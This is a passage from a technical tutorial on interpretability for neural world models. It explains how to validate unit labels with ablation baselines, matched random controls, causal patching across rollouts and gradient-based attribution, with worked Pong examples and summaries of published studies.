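Labels can also fail this test. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports ablations in a model that controls a robot. The robot's success rate stayed at 93% when the researchers chose what to ablate by its match with a concept, but fell by 14 percentage points when they chose by correlation with the robot's movements. Results can differ between two concepts in the same model. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that switching off 23 "Van Gogh" neurons in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 removed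 the painter's style but also affected unrelated concepts, while the model could still draw dogs with 14 "dog" neurons switched off.

A unit can also suppress the concept it is labelled with. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the most active features tended to inhibit the correct class. Ablating such a unit in a dynamics model would make the ball brighter, so the researcher should record the direction of each change as well as its size.

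### Choosing the replacement value

Zero is a natural "off" value only for units that are normally at zero. Suppose unit 37 has an activation of 6 at the 16 positions on the ball and 2 everywhere else. Setting it to 2 everywhere removes only its response to the ball, and the squared changes add up to 16 × 4² = 256. Setting it to 0 also changes the 4,080 positions away from the ball, which raises the sum to 16,896, or 66 times as much. If the paddles then disappear, the cause may be the missing background level rather than the missing response to the ball.

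*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the same problem by splitting a component's activation into a constant average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part.

Zero can also act as a strong signal. Suppose a unit in a recurrent state has the value 6 when the ball is high and 4 when it is low. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which studies such pairs of inputs in language models, places any replacement $v$ on a scale where the two normal values are +1 and −1:

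$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint, here 5. Zero gives −5. Instead of deleting the information about height, the edit pushes the unit five times as far from the midpoint as a low ball does. The paper finds that units specialised for a task rarely rest at zero.

The table lists the main alternatives, with their values for the convolutional unit 37.

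| Replacement | Value for unit 37 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes the background level too |
| Mean over all positions and frames | 2.016 | May be a value that the unit never takes |
| Most common value | 2 | Unclear if the unit has several common values |
| Map from another episode | 6 on a ball elsewhere, 2 in other places | Moves the unit's ball signal rather than removing it |
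| Constant that harms the model's predictions least | Found by optimisation | Takes extra fitting on separate data |

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes replacing a unit's output with its most common value, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes the optimised constant. Resampling, which copies a map from another episode, keeps each unit within its normal range. But as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, mean and resampled values delete only information that varies across the dataset. If every frame contains a ball, resampling can test whether unit 37 helps to place the ball, but not whether it is needed for a ball to appear. Using a separate mean for each position also preserves anything that stays in one place, such as the score display.

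Setting units to their mean activation can do more damage than setting them to zero. When Morcos and colleagues ablated growing sets of units in their CIFAR-10 networks, zero did significantly less damage. Their networks used an activation function that outputs zero for every negative input, so zero was a common value.

The simplest safeguard is to repeat the test with two or three different replacement values for the unit's activation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) did this after finding groups of neurons that each mattered mainly for one kind of task. Its main analysis replaced the neurons' activations with those from a matched input. When they were set to zero instead, accuracy still fell between 1.9 and 28.3 times as much on a group's own kind of task as on others. If ablating unit 37 erases the ball only when the replacement value is zero, the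 unit's label has much weaker support.

### Groups of units and matched random units

Ablating one component at a time can miss an effect when components are redundant, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found in an image classifier whose blocks adjust part of their computation to each input. Freezing that adjustment in any one block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points. The paper warns that a reader who saw only this figure would wrongly conclude that the model barely uses the adjustment.

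The researcher should therefore ablate the units with the highest IoU for "ball" in growing groups (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and compare each group with random groups that exclude units with a high IoU for "ball". The random groups should have about the same number of units and about the same total change when ablated. If eight ball units change by a total of 2,000 (in summed squares) and eight typical units change by only 400, ablating the ball units may do more harm simply because the edit is larger.

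Suppose the researcher obtains these invented results, with 200 random groups for comparison:

| Units ablated | Ball pixels lost | Paddle pixels lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 37 | 5% | 0% |
| 8 units with the highest IoU for "ball" | 80% | 3% |
| 8 random units, matched for size of change (average) | 6% | 5% |
| 64 units with the highest IoU for "ball" | 95% | 70% |

The second row supports "ball" as a label for the group, provided few or none of the random groups remove as much of the ball. If none of the 200 does, the chance that a random group would do so is roughly 1 in 200 or less. The first row gives little evidence that unit 37 matters by itself, and the last row shows why losing the ball is weak evidence when the paddles disappear too.

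Changes matched in size can still differ in influence, since later layers may weight some units far more than others. Partial ablation is a useful second check. The researcher moves the eight units a quarter of the way to their replacement values, then half, then three quarters. If the ball fades steadily while the paddles stay intact, the effect is unlikely to come from pushing the model into a state it has never been in. General damage is more likely if nothing happens until the last step and then the whole frame breaks up.

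## Causal tracing through a rollout

Causal tracing replaces unit 37's activation with the one it produced when the ball was somewhere else. If later layers use the unit to place the ball, the swap should move the predicted ball towards that position.

### Pairs of episodes that differ only in the ball

The researcher saves the simulator's state and makes two versions of one episode. The ball is in row 20 in one version, called the recipient, and in row 40 in the other, called the donor. The paddles, the score, the actions and the random numbers that the model draws are the same in both. The researcher runs the model on each version, then runs it on the recipient again with the donor's activation copied into unit 37. The researcher records the ball's predicted row each time.

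The researcher should shift the ball in every frame of the history. If only the last frame changes, the ball appears to jump 20 rows in one step, and the model may predict a very fast ball. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so it must be kept in the same place in both versions. Otherwise, the patch may also carry information about the paddle. In DIAMOND, each copied activation should come from the matching denoising run.

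For a convolutional unit, the researcher copies the entire map from the donor to the recipient. This removes the response at the recipient's ball and adds one at the donor's, so unlike an insertion, it doesn't require the model to draw a second ball.

Two checks can show whether the set-up works, and Liu and Chen ran both on their model of two colliding objects. They first gave the model the altered state as an ordinary observation and confirmed that it predicted the altered trajectory. If a model can't do this, we can't learn anything about the patched component from a failed patch. They then added the entire difference between the donor's and recipient's hidden states to the recipient's. In all 1,536 evaluations on freshly trained checkpoints, the result matched the donor's run to within numerical precision. A mismatch would suggest a bug, or random numbers that differ between the runs.

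### Recovery

The usual score is the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch restores:

$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{recipient}}{\text{donor} - \text{recipient}}$$

Suppose that the model predicts row 40 for the donor and row 20 for the recipient. (These numbers are invented.) Patching unit 37 gives row 24, and patching its whole layer gives row 36:

$$R_{\text{unit}} = \frac{24 - 20}{40 - 20} = 0.2 \qquad R_{\text{layer}} = \frac{36 - 20}{40 - 20} = 0.8$$

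The first result supports the label, because later layers respond to what unit 37 encodes about the ball's position. If the layer has 64 units and all of them contributed equally, each would recover 0.0125 of the shift, so unit 37 contributes 16 times its share. But it is not the only unit that carries the ball's position, because patching it alone leaves the ball much closer to its old row than to its new one. Patching the whole layer still misses a fifth of the shift, which must reach the output by another route, such as a U-Net's shortcut connections.

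The recoveries from patching single units may not add up to the recovery from patching the whole layer. To find out how unit 37 combines with the others, the researcher can patch every unit in the layer except unit 37. If the other 63 recover 0.6, a fifth of the shift depends on unit 37. If they recover 0.79, unit 37 is largely redundant.

A low recovery can also be an artefact of how the researcher measures the ball's position. Suppose the patched frame contains the original ball in row 20 and a ghost in row 40 that is a quarter as bright. The brightness-weighted centre of the two is row 24, which gives a recovery of 0.2 even though no ball has moved. The researcher should therefore count the balls as well as locate them. The original and donor balls in each pair should also be far apart, because if they are in rows 20 and 22, an error of one pixel changes the recovery by 0.5.

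Testing specificity requires a second set of pairs in which only a paddle's height differs. If unit 37 is specific, patching it should recover almost none of the paddle's shift.

### After the editing stops

The test could end here for an image classifier, but a dynamics model uses the altered prediction as input for its next one, and the rest of that input still comes from the recipient. DIAMOND takes four frames as input, so after a patch, one frame would have the ball in row 24 and three would have it near row 20. The model might return the ball to its old path, continue from the new position, or treat the jump as rapid motion.

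The researcher therefore patches once, lets the model run on with no further editing, and computes the recovery again at each later step $h$:

$$R_h = \frac{\text{patched}_h - \text{recipient}_h}{\text{donor}_h - \text{recipient}_h}$$

If the donor's ball is in row 52 eight steps later, the recipient's in row 32 and the patched ball in row 33, the recovery has fallen from 0.2 to 0.05. In that case, unit 37 affects the next frame but has little influence on the ball's later path. When a ball bounces in one run but not the other, the donor's and recipient's rows can cross, which brings the denominator of the recovery close to zero. For long rollouts, reporting the distance in pixels between the patched ball and the donor's is therefore safer. Repeating the patch at every step would instead test whether constant correction can keep the ball on a new path.

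### A reference patch and ten fitted edits

Yao and colleagues designed *RolloutFaith* around these two measurements. They tested DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM on Cartpole, CoinRun and Crafter, a survival game played on a grid of tiles. They gave each model real frames, let it make four predictions, made one edit during the fifth, and then let it make eight more on its own. The test set had 229 such moments from 133 episodes or game levels, and they ran each moment with three sets of random numbers.

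They scored each frame from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the real one, using tile accuracy in Crafter, cart and pole overlap in Cartpole, and terrain accuracy in CoinRun. The immediate gain is the edited run's score minus the unedited run's score in the edited frame. The sustained gain is the average of this difference over the next eight frames.

Their reference patch replaces an activation with the one the model computes from real observations of the same moment. Because the donor activation reflects what actually happened in the same episode, the patch corrects the model's own errors instead of moving an object to an arbitrary place. For DreamerV3 and STORM, those observations include the frame that the model must predict. The patch shows how much a correction at that point in the network could help, but not how easily anyone could find one without already knowing the correct outcome.

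The ten fitted edits could not use the reference activations at test time. They ranged from adding a fixed average correction to using small neural networks, and two of them came from linear probes. The inverse-probe edit calculates a change in the activations from the desired value of the probe's readout. The normalised-probe edit scales the probe's directions to equal length, then pushes the activations along them. The table gives average gains in percentage points.

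| Model and task | Reference patch, immediate | Reference patch, sustained | Inverse probe, sustained | Normalised probe, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.21 | −1.06 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 0.02 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | −0.03 | 0.54 |
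| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 | 1.44 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | −0.05 | 0.44 |

The reference patch improved later frames in all nine combinations, though in six of them the sustained gain was smaller than the immediate one. In the earlier example, STORM on CoinRun, the gain was 24 points in the edited frame and 9 points eight steps later. Yao and colleagues chose this atypical case because it shows a visible repair followed by a decline. The average immediate gain was about a quarter of the example's, and a little over half of it remained over the next eight frames.

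Only three of the 18 sustained gains from probe-derived edits exceeded one point, although the probes decode the same quantities that the scores depend on. Evidently, the direction a probe uses to decode the terrain is often a poor one for editing it. A failed probe edit is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a concept, since a patch at the same place may succeed.

An edit can fail because it is too small or because it points in the wrong direction. To tell which, Yao and colleagues rescaled the reference patch to the size of a fitted edit. One fitted edit, LoReFT, learns a correction within a few directions to make the edited frame more like the real one. On Crafter in DIAMOND, its sustained gain was 0.18. The reference patch gained 10.76 at full size but only 0.48 at LoReFT's size, so size was the main problem. On Crafter in STORM, LoReFT made predictions worse by 1.07 points,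 while the reference patch at the same size gained 3.43, so LoReFT's direction was wrong.

An intervention can produce a larger gain than the reference patch. On Cartpole in DreamerV3, LoReFT had a sustained gain of 3.22, against 0.92 for the reference patch, and it did better for each of the three sets of random numbers. Apparently, a model does not always predict best from the activation it computes from real frames.

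A second version of LoReFT was trained on the four frames after the edit instead of the edited frame. Its sustained gain was higher than the original's in five of the nine combinations. On Cartpole in DIAMOND the gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24, but on CoinRun in the same model it fell from 0.39 to −1.17.

Two things limit the use of these results to check a label. The models varied in quality, and DIAMOND's predictions on CoinRun were on average less accurate than repeating the last real frame. The edits also covered far more than a single unit. In DIAMOND, the reference patch replaced all 64 channels of a layer near the output, like the layer patch in the invented example, so it does not show what any one channel contributes.

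### What carries the effect forward

Yao and colleagues tested how an edit made in one frame reaches later ones. They let the model take one step after the edit, reset one part of its state to the value from the unedited run, and followed the rollout to step 24. If the gain disappears, the edit was reaching later frames through that part.

DIAMOND passes only images from one step to the next, so the researchers reset either the newest frame or the three before it. They reset either the sampled representation $z_t$ or the recurrent state $h_t$ in DreamerV3, and either the sampled representation or the transformer's stored history of earlier steps in STORM. The table shows the reference patch's average gain on Cartpole over steps 9 to 24, in percentage points.

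| Model | Nothing reset | Newest frame or sampled representation reset | Older frames, recurrent state or stored history reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 12.88 | −1.20 | 11.97 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| STORM | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

The effect came from the newest frame in DIAMOND, the recurrent state in DreamerV3, and both parts in STORM. The patterns were similar on the other two tasks, although STORM's gains there were smaller and less certain.

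A unit in one of DIAMOND's later layers can influence the future only through the frame it helps generate. If patching unit 37 produces a clear ball in a new row, the next prediction starts from an image of that ball, but if the patch produces a faint smear, the next prediction may leave the ball out. In DreamerV3, an edit to $z_t$ lasts by changing $h_t$, so $h_t$ matters most for persistence, but it has no activation map to dissect.

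Resetting one part also combines state from the edited and unedited runs in a way the model might never reach by itself, and this mismatch alone could harm the predictions. To control for this, the researchers repeated the resets after random edits of the same size. They did so only for DreamerV3 on Cartpole and for STORM on Cartpole and Crafter, not for DIAMOND. With the reference patch on Cartpole, resetting DreamerV3's recurrent state or either part of STORM's state harmed predictions clearly more than it did after a random edit. For STORM on Crafter, the difference was too uncertain to interpret.

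### Four directions among 192 numbers

A patch copies whatever the donor happened to contain. Liu and Chen asked whether a much smaller edit, made once and computed without a donor, could also put a 12-step rollout on a new course. The hidden state $z$ of their recurrent model is a list of 192 numbers. They collected 1,024 pairs of runs that differed only in one component of one object's velocity, subtracted the hidden states within each pair, and used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the differences. They call the space that these directions span a carrier. A linear regression then predicted how far to move along each direction from the current positions and velocities and the requested change. The edit is

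$$z^* = z + U_r c$$

where the $r$ columns of $U_r$ are the directions and $c$ lists the distances.

Of the carrier sizes tested (1, 2, 4, 8 and several larger numbers of directions), four was the smallest that passed the preregistered criteria. On the three fresh checkpoints, 87%, 100% and 71% of the test cases without a collision met the criteria. In cases where the objects would have collided and the edit changed what followed, the shares were 91%, 92% and 97%. The third checkpoint failed because too few of its cases without a collision met the criteria. An edit fitted at the seventh time step also worked, unchanged, at the fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth.

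The failure on positions shows why a patch needs controls. When Liu and Chen shifted an object by 0.05 to 0.20 units, the edited rollout passed the basic accuracy test in all three checkpoints, but rollouts with no edit or a random edit of the same size also passed. In every checkpoint, the edit also failed the comparison with an edit to the wrong object. One possible reason is that the accuracy test was too lenient to detect such small shifts. Without a collision, the largest velocity edit moves an object by about 0.8 units over 12 steps, whereas a position edit never moves it by more than 0.2. The result does not mean that the hidden state lacks information about position.

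Four is also the number of velocity components in this environment, two for each object, so it is tempting to assume that each direction stands for one of them. The mathematics gives no support for this. For any rotation matrix $O$ of the four directions,

$$U_4 c = (U_4 O)(O^\top c)$$

so a different set of axes produces exactly the same edit. The test can identify the four-dimensional space but not a meaning for any axis in it, and still less for any of the 192 numbers.

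Suppose one effective direction involves 16 units equally. If the direction has length 1, each unit has a weight of 1/4. If donor and recipient differ by 8 along this direction, each unit differs by 2. Patching one unit moves the state by 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 along the direction, a sixteenth of the way. If later layers respond in proportion, the recovery is about 0.06 for each unit and 1 for all 16 together. Dissection might label none of these units. Conversely, a unit with an excellent IoU for "ball" may have almost no weight in any direction that moves the ball.

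A researcher can measure the match directly. For unit $k$, the share of its axis that lies within the carrier is

$$s_k = \sum_{j=1}^{r} U_{kj}^2$$

This share runs from 0 to 1 and averages $r/n$ over $n$ units, or 4/192 = 0.021 here. A labelled unit with a share of 0.6 would be a good candidate for further tests, while one with 0.02 is no more involved than the average unit. The share depends on how the researcher scales the units, so the units should have comparable ranges. Liu and Chen did not label units or report this measure.

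Even a unit that lies entirely within the carrier would not necessarily store the velocity. In a linear approximation of the model's next step, only 1.6% of the edit's influence stayed within the carrier's four directions, and the rest spread into the other 188 dimensions. An edit can enter the model through the carrier, but the model maintains the effect elsewhere.

It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary dynamics models. Half of the training examples were trajectories with edited velocities, so the model was trained on the kind of change the carrier produces. Yao and colleagues adapted the same method to their three image-based models, where its sustained gain reached 1.09 points for DreamerV3 on Cartpole and no more than 0.38 anywhere else. They fitted it on only 15 to 36 moments per task, so the weak results may be due to too little data rather than the absence of a compact carrier.

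### When a successful patch misleads

The timing of the donor matters more in a dynamics model than in a classifier. When Yao and colleagues took their reference eight steps too early in DreamerV3 on Crafter, the immediate gain changed from 2.71 to −0.48. In Pong, a similar indexing error would put the ball back in an earlier position, and the researcher might conclude that unit 37 is mislabeled.

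A more basic problem is that changing a model's behaviour at some location does not prove that the behaviour resides there. The best-known evidence comes from language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined the common assumption that causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, and that this is the best layer to edit to change the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They added random noise to a sentence's subject, such as "Paris", restored the clean activations of five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back, using the same fraction as the recovery formula. They then changed each fact with ROME, which rewrites the weights of one layer.

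The tracing results explained 1.6% of the variance in how well the edits worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. This may be partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added no more than 3.2 percentage points with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact.

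Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, which is a different question from where an edit works best, and they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. For unit 37, a high recovery would support the claim that the unit carries the ball's position. It would not be evidence that retraining the unit's weights is the best way to change how the model handles balls, and a successful retraining would not confirm the tracing result.

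*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) repeated a study that used probes to pick 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads, which are components that move information between words, and edited them to make the model more truthful. With the original edits, these heads worked much better than random ones. When Wang and Veitch instead searched for the best edit at each location, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. The original result was therefore weaker evidence that the chosen heads encoded truthfulness than it had seemed. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had scored well on the probe.

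The experiment covers one model and one behaviour, but the same problem can arise in other models. An optimiser that may write anything into a component can use it to inject a signal that the component never normally carries. With enough freedom, a researcher could probably make many units in a dynamics model move the ball. Copying a donor's activation is a stricter test because the model produced that activation itself, and nobody tuned it to have an effect. Even so, a successful patch doesn't show that the location is unique. In a network without shortcut connections, all the information about the ball in the output has to pass through every layer, so patching any complete layer would give a recovery of 1. A researcher could single out unit 37 if its recovery were well above that of the other units in its layer, and above that of random groups whose activations change by the same amount.

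## Checking the label with attribution

Gradient-based attribution is much faster than causal tracing, so a researcher can use it to screen a whole layer and decide which units to patch or ablate. The scores are estimates, though, and the common methods estimate different quantities.

### Three questions about the ball

An attribution method explains one number by dividing it among a list of inputs. Three choices of number and inputs are useful for checking unit 37.

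| Question | Number to explain | What receives the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Which pixels drive unit 37? | The unit's activation, at one position or summed over its map | Pixels of the input frames |
| Which units drive the predicted ball? | The ball's brightness or row in the next frame | Activations in unit 37's layer |
| Which earlier frames drive a later prediction? | The ball's row several steps into a rollout | Whole input frames |

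Unlike dissection, pixel scores can reveal that a unit is active at the ball's location because of the paddle's pixels. Such a unit will have high overlap with the ball but low attribution to it.

Gradients require a number that changes smoothly, which rules out a segmentation tool's pixel count. For the ball's row, the researcher can use the brightness-weighted average

$$r = \frac{\sum_p y_p b_p}{\sum_p b_p}$$

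over a window around the predicted ball, where $b_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$ and $y_p$ is its row.

### Gradients, occlusion and integrated gradients

Let $F$ be the number to explain and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the inputs, which may be pixels or activations. The gradient

$$g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

measures how fast $F$ responds to a tiny change in $x_i$. To estimate the effect of a larger change, researchers often multiply it by $x_i - x'_i$, the input's distance from a baseline value that represents its absence. With a baseline of zero, this is called "gradient × input".

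Occlusion makes the larger change and reruns the model:

$$O_i = F(x) - F(x_1, \dots, x'_i, \dots, x_n)$$

For images, researchers usually cover a patch of pixels at a time. The same operation on a unit is ablation.

Integrated gradients come from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method moves all inputs together from the baseline to their actual values and accumulates the gradient along the way:

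$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the method to neurons inside a network. The simplest way to do this for a dynamics model is to treat the activations of unit 37's layer as the inputs to the rest of the model.

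### When two frames show the same ball

Suppose a model takes two frames, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the ball's brightness in each, from 0 for no ball to 1 for a normal one. The model draws a ball if either frame shows one:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$$

Both frames show the ball, so the input is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). The inputs sum to 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a tiny change to either has no effect and both gradients are zero. Erasing the ball from one frame leaves the output at $\min(1, 1) = 1$, so occlusion also gives zero for each frame.

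For integrated gradients, both inputs equal $\alpha$ at each point on the path, and their sum is $2\alpha$. The function rises until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and is flat from then on. Each gradient is therefore 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second:

$$\text{IG}_1 = \text{IG}_2 = (1 - 0)\left(\int_0^{0.5} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{0.5}^{1} 0\, d\alpha\right) = 0.5$$

The two scores add up to 1, the full difference between a ball and no ball. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network with this behaviour to show that gradients and single perturbations can both miss inputs that matter.

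Another model might draw a ball only if both frames show one, which $\min(x_1, x_2)$ describes. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley values for this function at the input (1, 3). An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when inputs are switched from the baseline to their actual values one by one, over all possible orders. The table gives the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$, all with a baseline of (0, 0).

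| Method | $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at (1, 1) | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

These results are all correct. The gradient shows whether a slightly dimmer ball would change the prediction, and occlusion shows whether hiding one of the frames would change it. Integrated gradients divide up the effect of brightening the ball in both frames at once. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their preference for their own answer over the Shapley answer in the second example is somewhat subjective.

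The first column also applies if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two redundant units instead of two frames. The gradient and the ablation can both be zero for a redundant unit that the model uses, so zeros from both are weak evidence that unit 37 is unused, and only slightly stronger than a zero from one.

### Choosing a baseline

A black image is the usual baseline in image work. When the court is also black, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so only the ball, the paddles and the score display can receive any attribution. The map will therefore look sensible whatever the network has learned.

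Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline by asking what difference the scores should explain. For the label "ball", a natural choice is the same history with the ball erased from every frame. Only the ball's pixels can then have nonzero scores, and by completeness the scores add up to the effect of erasing the ball. Repeating this for each paddle allows a comparison. If erasing the ball lowers unit 37's total activation by 60 and erasing a paddle lowers it by 55, "ball" is too narrow a label.

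### Which earlier frames matter

Suppose the ball moves in a straight line at constant speed and the model predicts its next row as

$$r_{t+1} = 2r_t - r_{t-1}$$

The gradients are 2 for the latest row and −1 for the one before, so both frames matter. The second gradient is negative because the model subtracts the earlier position to compute the speed.

To summarise how far back a model's evidence lies, a researcher can borrow a measure from *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), which calculates the average distance of important words from the end of a text. For frames, with $d_j$ the number of steps back from the latest frame and $A_j$ the frame's score, it becomes

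$$\text{CoM} = \frac{\sum_j d_j |A_j|}{\sum_j |A_j|}$$

Here the result is 1/3 of a frame. Without the absolute values it would be −1, which would place the evidence in the future. The average also needs a measure of spread, since it is 1 both for a model that uses only the frame one step back and for one that relies equally on the current frame and the frame two steps back.

The rules of the game do not determine which frames attribution should identify. For a ball moving in a straight line at constant speed, $1.5r_t - 0.5r_{t-2}$ gives the same prediction as $2r_t - r_{t-1}$, so two equally accurate models can rely on different frames.

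Rollouts complicate attribution in two ways. First, a real frame influences a later prediction through every predicted frame in between, and backpropagation multiplies the gradients of all those steps. If each step halves the gradient, 0.4% of it is left after eight steps. Second, a model that picks discrete tokens, such as IRIS, has no ordinary gradient through the choice of token. The researcher can still erase the ball from one input frame and rerun the rollout with the same random numbers.

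Three papers cover parts of this problem, but they explain classifications or planned actions rather than predicted frames. *READ* (2026) finds which parts of a video matter to a recurrent classifier by unrolling the recurrence in a single forward pass. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) uses a model closer to a dynamics model, which computes a recurrent state from an initial image and the predicted actions. It then uses gradients to map which parts of that image matter at each step. It rescales each step's map separately, so the maps can't show whether the image's influence fades over time. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a driving model that receives four frames from seven cameras, but it displays the scores only for the last frame and compares them by eye.

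### Randomising the weights

An attribution map should change if the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on the image classifier Inception v3. They randomized its weights in 17 stages, starting at the output, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They ran the same test on smaller networks that classify digits and clothing.

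Plain gradient maps changed when layers were randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, gave nearly the same map however many layers were random. A researcher who used it on an untrained dynamics model might still get a convincing outline of the ball.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on the measure. After several stages of randomization, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the absolute scores still had a rank correlation with the originals. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape remains visible even when the gradient is noise. The effect is strongest for images with a background of zeros, such as handwritten digits or a black Pong court. The signed correlation is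 therefore the one to report.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly permuted labels until they had memorised over 95% of the training set. Integrated gradients still showed the shape of the digit, although the signs changed. A dynamics model has no class labels, but a researcher could run a similar test by training a second copy on histories paired with next frames from other episodes.

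The weight test needs two adjustments for a dynamics model. First, a randomised model will probably not draw a ball, so the researcher has to explain the brightness at the fixed positions where the trained model put the ball. Second, to test a map of which pixels drive unit 37, the researcher has to randomise the layers up to and including the unit's own. Later layers don't affect the unit within a single pass, so randomising them would leave the map unchanged and make a good method appear to fail.

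Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation as a sign that they highlight what the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a map of random noise would also pass. Passing only rules out maps that ignore the weights, though failing is still informative.

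### Moving the ball

A stricter test compares unit 37's pixel attributions for two histories that differ only in the ball's position, as in causal tracing. If the unit responds to the ball, the attribution should move with it. If the attribution stays where it was, the unit is responding to a place on the screen. A second pair, in which only a paddle moves, tests whether the attribution follows the paddle instead. Both pairs are necessary because importance maps for Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents highlighted the ball even though the agents depended heavily on the opponent's paddle.

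Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did this kind of experiment on agents trained to play Atari games. They first collected 46 claims that 11 papers had based on saliency maps (another name for attribution maps). Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three claims of their own, using three kinds of map and a version of the games whose state they could edit directly.

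In Breakout, the maps highlighted the area around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When the researchers moved the whole brick pattern sideways, the attribution grew weaker or stronger depending on where the gap was, instead of simply moving with it. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down or set it to random values. These edits reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, yet the attribution to the score followed nearly the same course each time. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in attribution was between 0.04 and 0.27.

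The third claim was that Amidar enemies become more salient as they approach. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and attribution was between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five enemies. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them.

The Breakout result could also mean that the agent treats a gap on the left differently from one on the right, in which case the map was accurate and the human interpretation was wrong. The Amidar score is harder to explain this way, because the agent's behaviour changed while the map barely changed. All of these networks choose actions, so the results do not show how well the same maps would work on a dynamics model.

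### How often the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often found attribution methods disagreeing about the same prediction. The paper then compares six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on criminal records, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. But plain gradients disagreed strongly with the latter two methods, which both multiply by the input. We would expect this pattern if plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity while the other two measure contribution.

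On images, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions of an image by hiding them in many combinations, had a correlation of 0.90. The two pairs differ in both method and region size, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

Two maps can highlight the same object and still have a correlation near zero across pixels. If two maps of a 64 × 64 frame both put the 16 ball pixels at the top, in the same order, and rank the other 4,080 at random, their rank correlation is about 0.01. For Pong, it makes more sense to add up each map's scores within the ball, each paddle, the score display and the background, and compare the totals.

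*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to adjust, during training, how much attribution methods disagree. If training can make these methods agree, their agreement alone doesn't prove that they are right.

### Benchmarks with known answers

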